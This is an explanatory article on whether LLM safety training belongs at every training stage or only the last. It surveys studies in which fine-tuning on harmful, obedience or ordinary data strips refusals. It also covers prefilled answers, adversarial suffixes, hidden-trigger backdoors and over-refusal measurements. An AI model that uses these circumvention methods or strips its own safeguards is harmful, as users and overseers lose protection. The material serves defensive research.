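# Safety in staged model training: at every stage or only at the last

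## How models are trained in stages, and two views of where safety belongs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the model in a sequence of stages. Each stage has its own data and its own objective, which is the quantity that training pushes up or down. Each stage adjusts the weights left by the previous one. A saved copy of the weights at any point is called a checkpoint.

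Somewhere in the sequence the developer also trains the model for safety. In research on this subject, safety mostly has a fairly narrow meaning: the model should refuse requests for help with serious harm (malware, poisons, hate speech) and answer everything else. There are two main views about where this training belongs. Final-stage enforcement puts it at the end, just before release. Every-stage enforcement gives each stage its own safety data, objective or check. The choice between them depends on how much of what a model learns in one stage remains after the next, which is an empirical question.

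### The usual text pipeline

Few developers publish what they do at each stage. The Allen Institute for AI does, and its report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. OLMo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) of web pages, academic PDFs, code and the like. The objective is next-token prediction, which means making this loss as small as possible:

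$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. The loss is computed the same way for a lecture on toxicology as for a recipe for poisoning someone.

Midtraining uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. OLMo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion selected tokens, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering, with some worked reasoning and some instructions with answers. A short further stage of training on long documents produced the base model. Part of the instruction data in midtraining came from Tülu 3, an older instruction-tuning set that includes safety examples, as Li, Tang and colleagues note in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). So the base model may well have been trained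 on a few refusals before OLMo 3's official safety training began.

All training after the base model is called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model on them with the same next-token loss, often computed only on the answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, had about 2.27 million such examples. Roughly 90,000 of them, or 4%, came from safety datasets.

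Preference tuning works on pairs of answers. For each request $x$ there is a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

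Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, so the loss in this stage depends on the model from the previous one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to the reference. The shift $s_w$ is the logarithm of the factor by which the preferred answer's probability has changed since the stage began, and $s_l$ is the same for the rejected answer.

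The formula comes from an older reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximise the average reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another) between the model and the reference. The model that maximises this objective satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z$ depends only on the request. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving a loss that needs no separate reward model.

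The loss depends only on the gap between the two shifts, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. At the start both shifts are 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training brings the shift of the preferred answer to +2 and that of the rejected one to −3, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ is about 0.47. Shifts of −1 and −6 give the same loss, but the preferred answer is then *less* likely than before training. The loss also depends only on the requests in $D$. If $D$ holds no harmful requests, nothing in the formula directly affects how the model answers them.

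The meaning of "preferred" in the data also matters. For OLMo 3 Think, about 6% of the DPO prompts came from safety collections. The preferred answers came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B. This is a sensible way to teach reasoning, but it does not guarantee that the preferred answer to a harmful request is the safer one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored above their group's average. In OLMo 3 Think, the roughly 105,000 prompts cover mathematics, code, precise instruction following and general chat. There is no safety category, although some of the chat prompts again came from Tülu 3. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL term because it restricts how far the model can move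 and they saw no instability without it. A clipping rule still limits each update, but no term in the objective ties the model to the checkpoint where the stage began.

A customer may then add another stage. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the service as training an OpenAI model on examples for a specific use, and the company's interface lists supervised, DPO and reinforcement methods. OpenAI is winding this platform down and has closed it to new users, but anyone with the hardware can still fine-tune a model whose weights are public, such as OLMo 3.

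Models that take images as well as text go through an additional sequence of training stages. The developer starts from a pretrained language model, the backbone, and attaches an image encoder through a small connector. In feature alignment, the connector learns, typically from images with captions, to turn image features into inputs that the backbone can use. The model is then trained on questions about images with their answers, which is called visual instruction tuning, and sometimes goes through preference tuning on pairs of answers about images. Which weights change at each step varies between recipes. Feature alignment is different from safety alignment, which means that a model behaves as people want. A vision-language model can have excellent feature alignment and still explain how to build a bomb shown in an image.

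### Why safety has to survive the last stage

Number the stages from 1 to $n$ and write $\theta_k$ for the weights after stage $k$. Then

$$\theta_k = T_k(\theta_{k-1})$$

where $T_k$ is the training done in stage $k$. Users send their requests to $\theta_n$ and to nothing else. If the model refused to explain nerve agents at $\theta_3$, that refusal protects nobody unless stages 4 to $n$ leave it standing. So safety has to survive the last stage, and a safe checkpoint in the middle of the sequence is worth only what the rest of training leaves of it.

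Stated like this, the argument is close to trivial. It becomes substantive when we ask what $n$ is. A developer who releases $\theta_n$ may think the sequence is over, while a customer is about to produce $\theta_{n+1}$ by training the model further. When developers publish intermediate checkpoints, as the Allen Institute does, the sequence stops early for some users. The argument covers only harm that reaches users, and a model that acts with tools during training can do damage before release.

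*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) provides evidence on whether later stages disturb safety in an ordinary, well-run pipeline. It measured twelve 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoints on two sets of test requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The unsafe rates below are the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer. "Instruct" is the version of OLMo 3 that answers directly, without long reasoning.

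| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

In OLMo 3, instruction tuning produced nearly all of the safety gain, and later stages reversed some of it. On AILuminate, the final Instruct model was about twice as likely to answer unsafely as its SFT checkpoint. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, even though both DPO sets contained safety prompts. The RL that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The way the preference pairs were built might explain the rise under DPO, but nobody has isolated that cause. The Think and Instruct branches also differ in data and objectives, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

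Ettinger and colleagues published their own safety score for the same stages, and it shows the opposite change from SFT to DPO. Higher is better on this score, which rose from 65.8 to 67.7 for Think 7B and from 89.5 to 89.9 for Instruct 7B. Both results can be true because the test sets differ. A developer who looked only at the in-house score would have had no reason to worry about the DPO stage.

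### Where the training could go

The survival argument constrains $\theta_n$. It leaves open how the developer gets there, and three quite different plans are compatible with it.

The developer can put safety training last, which answers the argument most directly because no later stage follows to undo it. The developer can also look at how the finished model fails and train on those failures. Repeating this training takes relatively little time. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, all of post-training took about 9 days, against about 47 for pretraining and midtraining. Late safety training can also work on a model that already has some. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) added SFT and DPO for safety in many languages to released OLMo 3 checkpoints. On one of its measures, where lower is better, the released 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint scored 15.4% and a version with the additional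 safety stages scored 0.8%.

The main objection to this plan is that the last stage of training may not stay last. Stanford HAI (2024) warned that a customer can accidentally weaken a model's safety by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Li and colleagues also worry that safety training done only in post-training may change how the model behaves but leave its underlying capabilities mostly intact, where an attacker could still elicit them.

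The developer can instead repeat safety work at every stage. The best argument for this starts with the OLMo table. If each stage changes the weights, and some stages make the model less safe, then safety data in each stage can counteract the damage as it happens, before errors accumulate. Measuring safety at each stage also shows where a loss occurred. If the developer compares only the base model with the final Instruct model, the Instruct pipeline looks like a success and the rise after SFT is hidden. Another, more practical reason is that pipelines branch, so a middle checkpoint of one model can be the starting point of another. OLMo 3 Instruct, for example, began its own SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint. The drawback is that every stage needs safety data, and the repetition may reduce capability. OLMo 3 also shows that including safety prompts in a stage's data does not guarantee that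 the stage leaves the model safer.

Alternatively, the developer can introduce safety early in training, in a form that lasts through later stages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, cite work in which poisoned text making up as little as 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that outlasted extensive fine-tuning. Safety introduced early might last in the same way. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tested this directly on small Qwen3 models by including safety in midtraining, then running SFT on general data with no safety prompts, and found that the models kept most of their safety.

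Li and colleagues started earlier, in pretraining. They inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, after about every hundred words of the training text, and trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on it. The model held up better than an ordinary one against four kinds of attack, including harmless fine-tuning. But they also inserted verdicts into the SFT data, so the result supports starting in pretraining and continuing through SFT, and doesn't show that the pretraining verdicts would have been enough alone.

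The three plans are logically compatible, and which one is best depends a good deal on who trains last. If the developer keeps the weights and sells no fine-tuning, this argument strongly favors putting safety at the end. If outsiders can add stages, only safety measures that persist through further training will help against them, whichever stage those measures were added in. The experiments behind these judgements mostly involve models of 1 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the largest models in use, and persistence in particular could be different in larger models.

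### Training for safety and testing for it

Under this argument, safety training can go at any stage that leaves the final weights $\theta_n$ safe, but testing must be done on those weights, because a test only measures the weights it is run on. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure automatically screens a customer's fine-tuning data, then tests the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. The screen alone would miss data that is harmless in itself but makes the model harmful.

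*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model of about 1 billion weights, describes three attempts to use DPO for safety. In one attempt, the model ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one nearly every time during training, but when it wrote its own replies to 16 harmful requests from outside the training set, it refused none of them. This can happen because the DPO loss measures the gap between two fixed answers, not what the model would write on its own. The report also acknowledges that three of its other tests used checkpoints from before the safety SFT, so they provide little evidence about the released model.

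The standard measure of danger is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. The figure depends on what counts as harmful and how hard the attacker tries. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 and counts scores of 3 or more as harmful. Li and colleagues report two figures, one that counts every answer without a recognisable refusal phrase and one that relies on another model's judgement. An attacker can ask outright, add a string of text that a search program has found to break refusals, start the model's answer with "Sure, here is", or fine-tune the weights. The three models that Li and colleagues compared all had an ASR near zero when asked outright and differed only under stronger attacks. An ASR therefore means very little unless the attack is specified, and figures from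 different papers are rarely comparable.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Test sets for over-refusal contain requests that sound harmful but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The two measures can move sharply in opposite directions. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) studied looped language models, which pass a text through the same layers a number of times that is set when the model is used. For one model after SFT, going from one pass to two with the same weights cut the ASR on plain harmful requests from 37.15% to 8.97%, but raised over-refusal on the XSTest set from 1.2% to 62.8%. Much of the roughly fourfold drop in ASR may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, which the ASR alone would not show.

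The last measure is the safety tax, the capability a model loses through safety training. This loss can be large or small. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on text about an artificial world of drugs and outcomes, controlling every sentence it learned from. When they removed all text that mentioned a bad outcome, attacks almost stopped working, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%, because a model that has never read about side effects cannot answer questions about them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the final stretch of pretraining in a model of about 1 billion weights, gave each variant identical SFT and DPO, and found that the safety variant lost an average of 0.9 percentage points across four capability tests.

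Adding safety training can lower or raise a model's average score, depending on what it is compared with. In trials for OLMo 3, run on older OLMo 2 models, Ettinger and colleagues added safety examples to a base set of 100,000 training examples. The direct-answer model's average score fell from 29.0 to 27.0, with a drop from 23.2 to 14.0 on one coding test. The reasoning model's average rose from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of that gain came from a chat benchmark, and the reasoning model's base set was all reasoning problems, so almost any ordinary conversation might have helped. A safety tax is always measured against some other use of the same training, so a comparison with a weak alternative will show no tax.

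## Chat models that lose their safety in later fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a released chat model adds a training stage after the one its developer thought was last. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how such a stage affects refusals in Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only by uploading data to OpenAI. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are historical, though later papers still use the same data.

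The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the rates below are the share of answers that got a 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
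| 10 examples teaching obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. The obedience row shows each model's highest rate across several training lengths.

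Training on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service and took only five weight updates on Llama. The obedience examples contained nothing harmful, and none of the filters tested flagged them.

The last three rows matter more for this subject because the fine-tuning in them wasn't meant to make the models unsafe. The datasets are ordinary and popular, and training made only one pass through each. The damage was smaller than in the earlier rows but still large compared with where the models began. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with requests in other categories.

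Qi, Zeng and colleagues also tried mixing refusals into the customer's data. When they added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 refusals to Alpaca lowered it to 21.8%, which reversed less than half of the increase, and adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%).

### Safety in the first few words

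Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that later fine-tuning easily undoes safety training because that training mostly changes the first few tokens of each answer.

Their simplest evidence comes from base models. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had learned from pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. So safety training can succeed just by making the opening words of a refusal likely.

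To check whether real safety training does this, the team took harmful answers written by a jailbroken model and compared each chat model with its own base model at every position $k$ in the answer:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, given the request $x$ and the harmful answer so far. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. As a result, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty.

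A little algebra shows why training stops there. Write a harmful answer $h$ as its first token $h_1$ and the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can reduce the product to zero by reducing only the first factor to zero. Nothing in the usual data discourages this. People who write example answers don't write ones that start giving bomb instructions and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuation, so it is never penalised for it.

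This also explains why the safety is lost so quickly. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model had given those openings very low probability, so the loss and the updates were largest at the positions the safety depended on.

Harmless data can have a similar effect by accident. Chat models have learned to start helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in a dataset of summaries or database queries start directly with the answer. The first updates therefore change the opening tokens a lot, and may disturb refusals too. On SamSum, a set of dialogues with summaries, the ASR reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

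Qi, Panda and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but a result in their appendix supports it rather well. They repeated the fine-tuning with a warm-up, which keeps the first ten updates small. The ASR after SamSum was 3.8% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were just as good. After a database-query set, it was 3.3% instead of 15.4%. The warm-up did not help against the harmful examples (89.4% against 88.9%). For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, which they trained with a lower learning rate, the ASR never went above 2.9% on any of the three harmless datasets. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore break safety but does not always do so, and in these 7-billion-weight models a good part of the damage came from careless settings.

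The researchers then tried to make the safety deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and left out the harmful opening half the time. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions with its own earlier answers. The table gives the ASR with and without this extra training.

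| Test | Original chat model | With deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 harmful tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| After fine-tuning on SamSum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The deeper model lost about two points on a test of general helpfulness. It held up well against accidents and badly against malice.

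Their other remedy changes the customer's fine-tuning. It uses a modified loss that tightly limits how much the probabilities of the first five tokens can change and barely restricts later tokens. Together with the warm-up, it held the ASR after the 100 harmful examples to 4.6%, though accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The low ASR is impressive, but the method only helps if whoever runs the training chooses to use that loss.

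Later work suggests that shallowness isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with preference training that proceeds in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed harmful tokens about three times as much in total, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn while models were partway through harmful answers. The model's internal state at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text, and did so better the longer the answer had run. Information that the text is harmful therefore seems to be available deep into an answer, but ordinary safety training doesn't reliably connect it to the choice of the next word.

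### The argument that models resist alignment

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the fragility to the amount of data in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and they argue that later fine-tuning makes a model fall back towards whatever it learned from the most data.

The argument relies on compression. Any model that predicts text can also compress it. A token with predicted probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The sum of these bits is the training loss, apart from the base of the logarithm. Training a model on several datasets is therefore like designing one compression scheme for all of them, and a scheme of limited size saves the most space by suiting the largest dataset.

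Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller set from some later fine-tuning. Write $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two sets. The main theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 10,000 times more pretraining data than alignment data, a little new data shifts performance on the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the soft spring much further than the stiff one, and here the amount of data plays the part of stiffness.

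The theorem needs strong assumptions. All tokens are 0 or 1. The model learns each answer perfectly to a certain depth, which grows with the model's size, and learns nothing beyond it. The datasets are independent, and the probabilities in all of them follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the theory's main limitation.

Another assumption matters more for the question of where safety data should go. The theorem treats the model as trained on all three datasets together, so a refusal counts the same whether the model sees it early or late in training. The theorem offers some encouragement for putting safety data in pretraining, but only because pretraining has room for a lot of data, not because it comes first.

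Ji and colleagues also treat the sign of $\gamma_i$ inconsistently. They define it as a constant minus the code length, so a higher value means better compression, yet they interpret a rise as worse compression. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the model gets *better* at the alignment data as the new data grows. The factor of $k$ doesn't depend on the sign, but the direction of the effect does, so the claim that models snap back has to rest on the experiments.

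One of the two main experiments tested "resistance". Researchers saved three checkpoints during instruction tuning, collected answers from each, and then trained checkpoints on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights and three datasets. Many of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2730 against 0.2809 for Llama-2-7B on safety data. The lower loss might also just mean that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

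The "rebound" experiment is more convincing. The team trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on a larger number of safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and to a lower level than that of the other models before the decline levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared when the team used positive and negative film reviews instead, and the rebound still occurred at 72 billion weights.

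However, the second round of data in these experiments was always the opposite of the first. The experiments therefore provide evidence about deliberately reversing earlier training, but little about fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as a customer's invoices.

### A toy model of partial reversal

An invented model helps to show what is at stake in the choice between early and late safety. Suppose the base model has an ASR of $b$, safety training lowers it to $s$, and a later stage undoes a fraction $r$ of that gain. The final ASR is

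$$s + r(b - s) = (1-r)\,s + r\,b$$

With $b = 40\%$, $s = 2\%$ and $r = 0.25$, the result is 11.5%. With a safer base model, where $b = 10\%$, and the same $s$ and $r$, it is 4%. Both models looked equally safe at release, with an ASR of 2%, and the difference showed only after the next stage.

Better safety training at the end can't close this gap. Even with a perfect $s = 0$, the first model ends at 10%, because the term $rb$ remains. The gap also grows with more stages. If a second stage undoes another quarter of the remaining gain, the first model reaches about 18.6% and the second 5.5%. So in the toy model, early safety training limits the damage from later stages that the developer doesn't control.

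Real measurements give a rough idea of $r$. For OLMo 3 Instruct, whose unsafe rates appear in the earlier table, the stages after SFT undid about 16% of the gain on AILuminate and under 3% on SORRY-Bench. For Llama-2-7B, the figures from Qi, Panda and colleagues give an $r$ of about 0.33 for fine-tuning on SamSum, about 0.03 for school mathematics, and about 1.3 for the 100 harmful examples. These estimates are crude because the base and fine-tuned rates come from separate tests.

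An $r$ above 1 means that the model ended up less safe than its base model, which "undoing" in the toy model can't explain. Harmful examples evidently teach something new, such as how to follow a harmful instruction competently. $r$ also depends heavily on the training setup. The warm-up alone cut it from about 0.33 to 0.03 on SamSum, roughly the same effect as making the base model ten times safer.

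The rebound result is a bigger problem for the toy model, in which more safety training never hurts as long as $r$ is fixed. If Ji and colleagues are right, $r$ increases with the amount of safety training, at least when the later data is hostile, and then a lower $s$ can lead to a worse final result. Changing $b$ may also change $r$. A base model might have a low $b$ only because it is bad at following instructions, in which case ordinary instruction tuning will bring the danger back. The toy model gives a reason to test whether early safety lowers the final ASR, but the test has to be done on models with safety data in their pretraining text.

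### Repairing the model after each fine-tuning

Defenders of final-stage enforcement can reasonably reply that the provider can repair the model whenever fine-tuning damages its safety. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a cheap way to do this for companies that fine-tune models for their customers.

The provider starts by deliberately damaging a copy of its model. In each round, it trains the copy a little on harmful answers and ordinary tasks. It then freezes the copy and trains a patch, a small set of additional weights, so that the patched copy refuses harmful requests and still does the tasks. The next round damages the copy further, and the provider trains the patch to correct for that damage too. After the last round, the provider adds the same patch to every customer's fine-tuned model.

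The paper compares TRACE with six other defences. RESTA and EnchTable also add a patch, which they get by subtracting a deliberately unsafe model from the safe one. SafeLoRA and SafeDelta suppress the parts of the customer's update that appear to threaten safety. OneShot briefly trains the finished model on safety data, and SPF constrains the fine-tuning while it runs. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The safety rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe, so higher is better here.

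| Defence | Safety after 500 harmful examples | Safety after 1,000 harmful examples | Safety after mathematics plus 500 harmful examples | Mathematics accuracy in the mixed case | Seconds per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11% | 12% | 40% | – |
| RESTA | 15% | 8% | 21% | 43% | 6.7 |
| EnchTable | 16% | 10% | 22% | 43% | 430 |
| SafeLoRA | 8% | 23% | 92% | 33% | 123 |
| SafeDelta | 12% | 15% | 98% | 2% | 27 |
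| SPF | 11% | 10% | 15% | 29% | 2,343 |
| OneShot | 67% | 13% | 33% | 40% | 15 |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0.4 |

TRACE also needs about 21 minutes of preparation, once per base model. With only 100 harmful examples, the older methods RESTA, EnchTable and OneShot each restored Llama's safety to 99% or 100%, but they failed on larger harmful sets. Strengthening the repair makes the models less useful. At its strongest setting, RESTA reached 74.4% safety on one customer's model, while accuracy on another customer's summaries fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. TRACE seems to work because of the gradual damage, since a patch trained only on the undamaged model reached 16% safety, and one trained only on the most damaged copy reached 9%.

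The size of these gains depends on the judge. After the 500 harmful examples, the classifier rated only 10% of the undefended Llama's answers safe, and 5% for the other model tested, Qwen3.5-9B. But when a GPT model judged the answers with a different scoring guide, the undefended model refused 58% of harmful requests after the same training. TRACE raised that to 96%, which is still a big improvement but a much smaller one. Strangely, the classifier also gave safety rates of about 5% or less to two broken patches that made the model produce gibberish, repeating the same tokens over and over.

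Li, He and colleagues also report no safety rate for customers who fine-tune on purely harmless data, though they measured accuracy in that case. They did not test over-refusal either, which is a real worry because they trained the patch on a single stock refusal. Hidden triggers are another gap. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo so that it answered 4.2% of plain harmful requests harmfully, but 63.3% when the request included a few secret words. A provider who checked such a model with only plain requests would pass it. Nobody has shown that the TRACE patch removes such a trigger, or that it works on models much larger than 9 billion weights.

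All of this assumes that the provider keeps the weights and applies the patch itself. When the weights are public, the developer never sees the fine-tuned model, so whoever fine-tuned it has to make the repair. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that open-source training tools could mix in safety data by default, which would help people who don't think about the problem. A developer could also publish a patch for others to add. But someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safety won't add it back, so the developer's only defense is whatever safety was in the weights at release. Even with the deeper refusal training, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 55% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

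## Vision-language models built on a safe chat model

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless datasets, including one of questions about images, weakened its refusals. Many developers make vision-language models with this kind of training, taking a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and teaching it to accept images. Like customers who fine-tune a released model, they add a new stage after somebody else's safety training. The new stage also adds a kind of input that the safety training never covered.

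### The LLaVA recipe

LLaVA is a family of open vision-language models with a simple, widely copied design. Version 1.5, which most of the 2024 studies used, has three parts. The image encoder is CLIP, an OpenAI model that divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The connector is a two-layer neural network, and the backbone is the chat model.

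A language model starts by replacing every token with a vector, called its embedding. The connector's vectors join the same sequence, so the backbone processes a picture as if it were several hundred extra words. Write $I$ for the image, $x$ for the text, $E$ for the encoder, $C_\phi$ for the connector with weights $\phi$, and $F_\theta$ for the backbone with weights $\theta$. The model's predictions are then

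$$F_\theta\big(C_\phi(E(I)),\ \text{emb}(x)\big)$$

Both training stages use the ordinary next-token loss. They differ in their data and in which weights change.

| Part | Feature alignment | Visual instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | frozen | frozen |
| Connector | trained | trained |
| Backbone | frozen | trained |

Feature alignment trains the connector to produce vectors that make the unchanged backbone write the correct caption. Visual instruction tuning changes the backbone too.

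If a user sends text with no image, the model doesn't use the connector, and the prediction is $F_\theta(\text{emb}(x))$. Feature alignment changes $\phi$ but not $\theta$, so even without safety data, the model answers text-only requests exactly as it did before this stage. In the toy model of partial reversal, $r$ is 0 for text.

The guarantee doesn't cover requests with images, because the backbone's safety training used only real words, and the connector's vectors don't have to match the embedding of any real word. Freezing the backbone therefore doesn't prevent two problems. The harm may be in the picture, as when someone sends a photo of a pipe bomb and asks how to make "this", so the text alone contains nothing to refuse. Or the harm may be in the text, but adding a picture keeps the model from refusing. Even for text-only requests, the guarantee ends once the second stage starts training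 the backbone.

### What the recipe did to LLaMA-2 Chat

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, applied this recipe to LLaMA-2 Chat 7B and repeated the experiment with Vicuna 7B, another chat model. They first ran the LLaVA training data through a classifier for unsafe text and another for unsafe images, and deleted every example that either flagged, so harmful training data probably doesn't explain much of what they found.

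In the table, text ASR is an average over two benchmarks and image ASR over three. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest, and helpfulness is average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks about images. The last two rows for each backbone add VLGuard, a safety dataset with images.

| Model | Text ASR | Image ASR | Over-refusal | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
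| After the LLaVA recipe | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3 |
| Safety data mixed into instruction tuning | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1 |
| Safety data used last | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.6% | – | 27.3% | – |
| After the LLaVA recipe | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1 |
| Safety data mixed into instruction tuning | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9 |
| Safety data used last | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9 |

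Text ASR rose about fivefold for both backbones, but LLaMA-2 Chat's average on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after the adaptation. Image ASR was 96.2%, which means that the refusals learned from text hardly applied to these requests. There is no earlier figure for comparison because the backbone couldn't take images.

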